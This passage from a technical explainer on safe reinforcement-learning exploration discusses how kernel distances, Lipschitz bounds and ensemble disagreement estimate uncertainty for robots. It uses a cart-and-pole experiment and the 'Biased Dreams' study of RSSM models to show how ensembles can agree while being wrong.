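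Every episode had at most 500 steps, so the worst cart-and-pole run failed in no more than 2.7% of its episodes. The agent reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an ordinary learner that made far more mistakes. With both thresholds lowered to 30, the agent made no mistakes but reached very few goals. On the drone, the safe agent reached almost as many goals as the ordinary one.

The result depended heavily on the simulation phase. One of the four safety policies for the cart and pole had no failures in three runs, while the worst had more than 25. All the failures happened after the safety policy took over, so the switch came too late, as it did with PI-SRL's helicopter.

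Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues offer no safety theorem. They say one would require both strong assumptions about the dynamics and a safety policy with near-perfect knowledge. They ran both phases in simulation, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on a real robot that behaves differently from its simulator.

### The distance inside the kernel

None of these agents looks up the nearest stored state, but a Gaussian process still relies on a distance. Its standard deviation depends on where the agent has measured, but not on the values it measured. For a single measurement with noise of 0.1 and the kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$, the standard deviation is below 0.5 exactly when the distance $d$ to that measurement is below 0.53 metres. A rule that calls a state known when the standard deviation is below 0.5 is therefore the same as PI-SRL's rule with $\theta = 0.53$.

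The limit $B$ on the norm is also a Lipschitz constant in disguise. Any function $f$ with a norm of at most $B$ satisfies

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le B\sqrt{k(x,x)+k(y,y)-2k(x,y)}.$$

For this kernel, the square root is a metric. So the designer chooses a distance by choosing a kernel, and bounds the rate of change by choosing $B$.

The distance is harder to see with neural networks because nobody writes it down. Two situations count as similar if the networks respond to them in similar ways, which depends on the architecture, training data and training procedure. An advantage is that networks can learn to treat distant but equivalent places as alike, much as ASE does with the analogies its designer supplies.

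Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues explicitly assume that an unvisited state near a visited safe one is probably safe too if it is far enough from failure. They therefore rely on a continuous function that measures closeness to failure. They note one drawback, which is that continuity tends to make the critics classify some unsafe states as safe.

Calibration takes the place of the Lipschitz constant and is just as hard to verify. As and colleagues mention methods that use data to recalibrate a neural network's error bars. Like estimates of $L$, these methods work only where there are data, but calibration by definition requires the bounds to hold at every state-action pair, including those the agent has avoided because they might be dangerous.

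### When the networks agree and are wrong

Suppose a robot has practised only on dry ground, where one command always moves it 10 centimetres. Three metres from where it practised, it reaches a wet patch that its sensors register as dry, with a ledge 20 centimetres ahead. Five networks predict that the command will move it 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1 centimetres, a standard deviation of about 0.06 centimetres. Because the spread is so small, the agent treats the state-action pair as known and carries out the command, but the robot slides 25 centimetres and falls off the ledge.

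The five predictions are not independent evidence, because all the networks were trained on data from the same dry ground and nothing in that data made their predictions differ. PI-SRL would probably have done better here, since three metres is far beyond any sensible threshold, so the baseline would have taken over.

More pessimism would not easily fix this. The designer would have to multiply the standard deviation by about 240 to include the true outcome. If the networks differ by the same amount on dry ground, the error bars there would also extend 15 centimetres on each side, and the robot could hardly move. An overestimated Lipschitz constant has the same effect.

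Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a related failure in RSSMs. They trained these models on four simulated control tasks, with five runs per task, and added an ensemble of five networks that each predicted one step ahead. They had the models predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's under the same actions.

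The error grew along the imagined paths from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement between the networks stayed low on paths from familiar states. On paths from unfamiliar states it started high but quickly fell to the same low level, even though the error was still growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the imagined path drifts towards latent states that were common in training, even when the real system goes elsewhere. Disagreement is then low because the networks are predicting from a familiar state that the robot isn't in. The models also predicted too much reward on these paths.

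ActSafe's planner applies its disagreement penalty along imagined paths of the same general kind. If its ensemble behaves similarly, the penalty will shrink when the predictions go wrong. This remains an inference, because Berger and colleagues did not test ActSafe and its ensemble is built differently. They also found that in an ensemble that worked directly with positions and speeds instead of images, unfamiliar starts led to unstable predictions and to the high disagreement that a safe explorer needs as a warning.

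Disagreement between critics can also be a useful warning. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found that in a typical cart-and-pole failure, the critics' estimates differed enormously before the mistake. Their switching rule did not use this disagreement, and they suggest including it.

How often disagreement misses a serious error is still unclear. Berger and colleagues plot average error and average disagreement, which shows that the two can diverge but not how often they do. A safety engineer would need to know what fraction of low-disagreement state-action pairs have large errors, especially just outside the region where the robot collected its data. Measuring this on a physical robot means trying those actions, so the figure for dangerous actions would have to come from a simulator.
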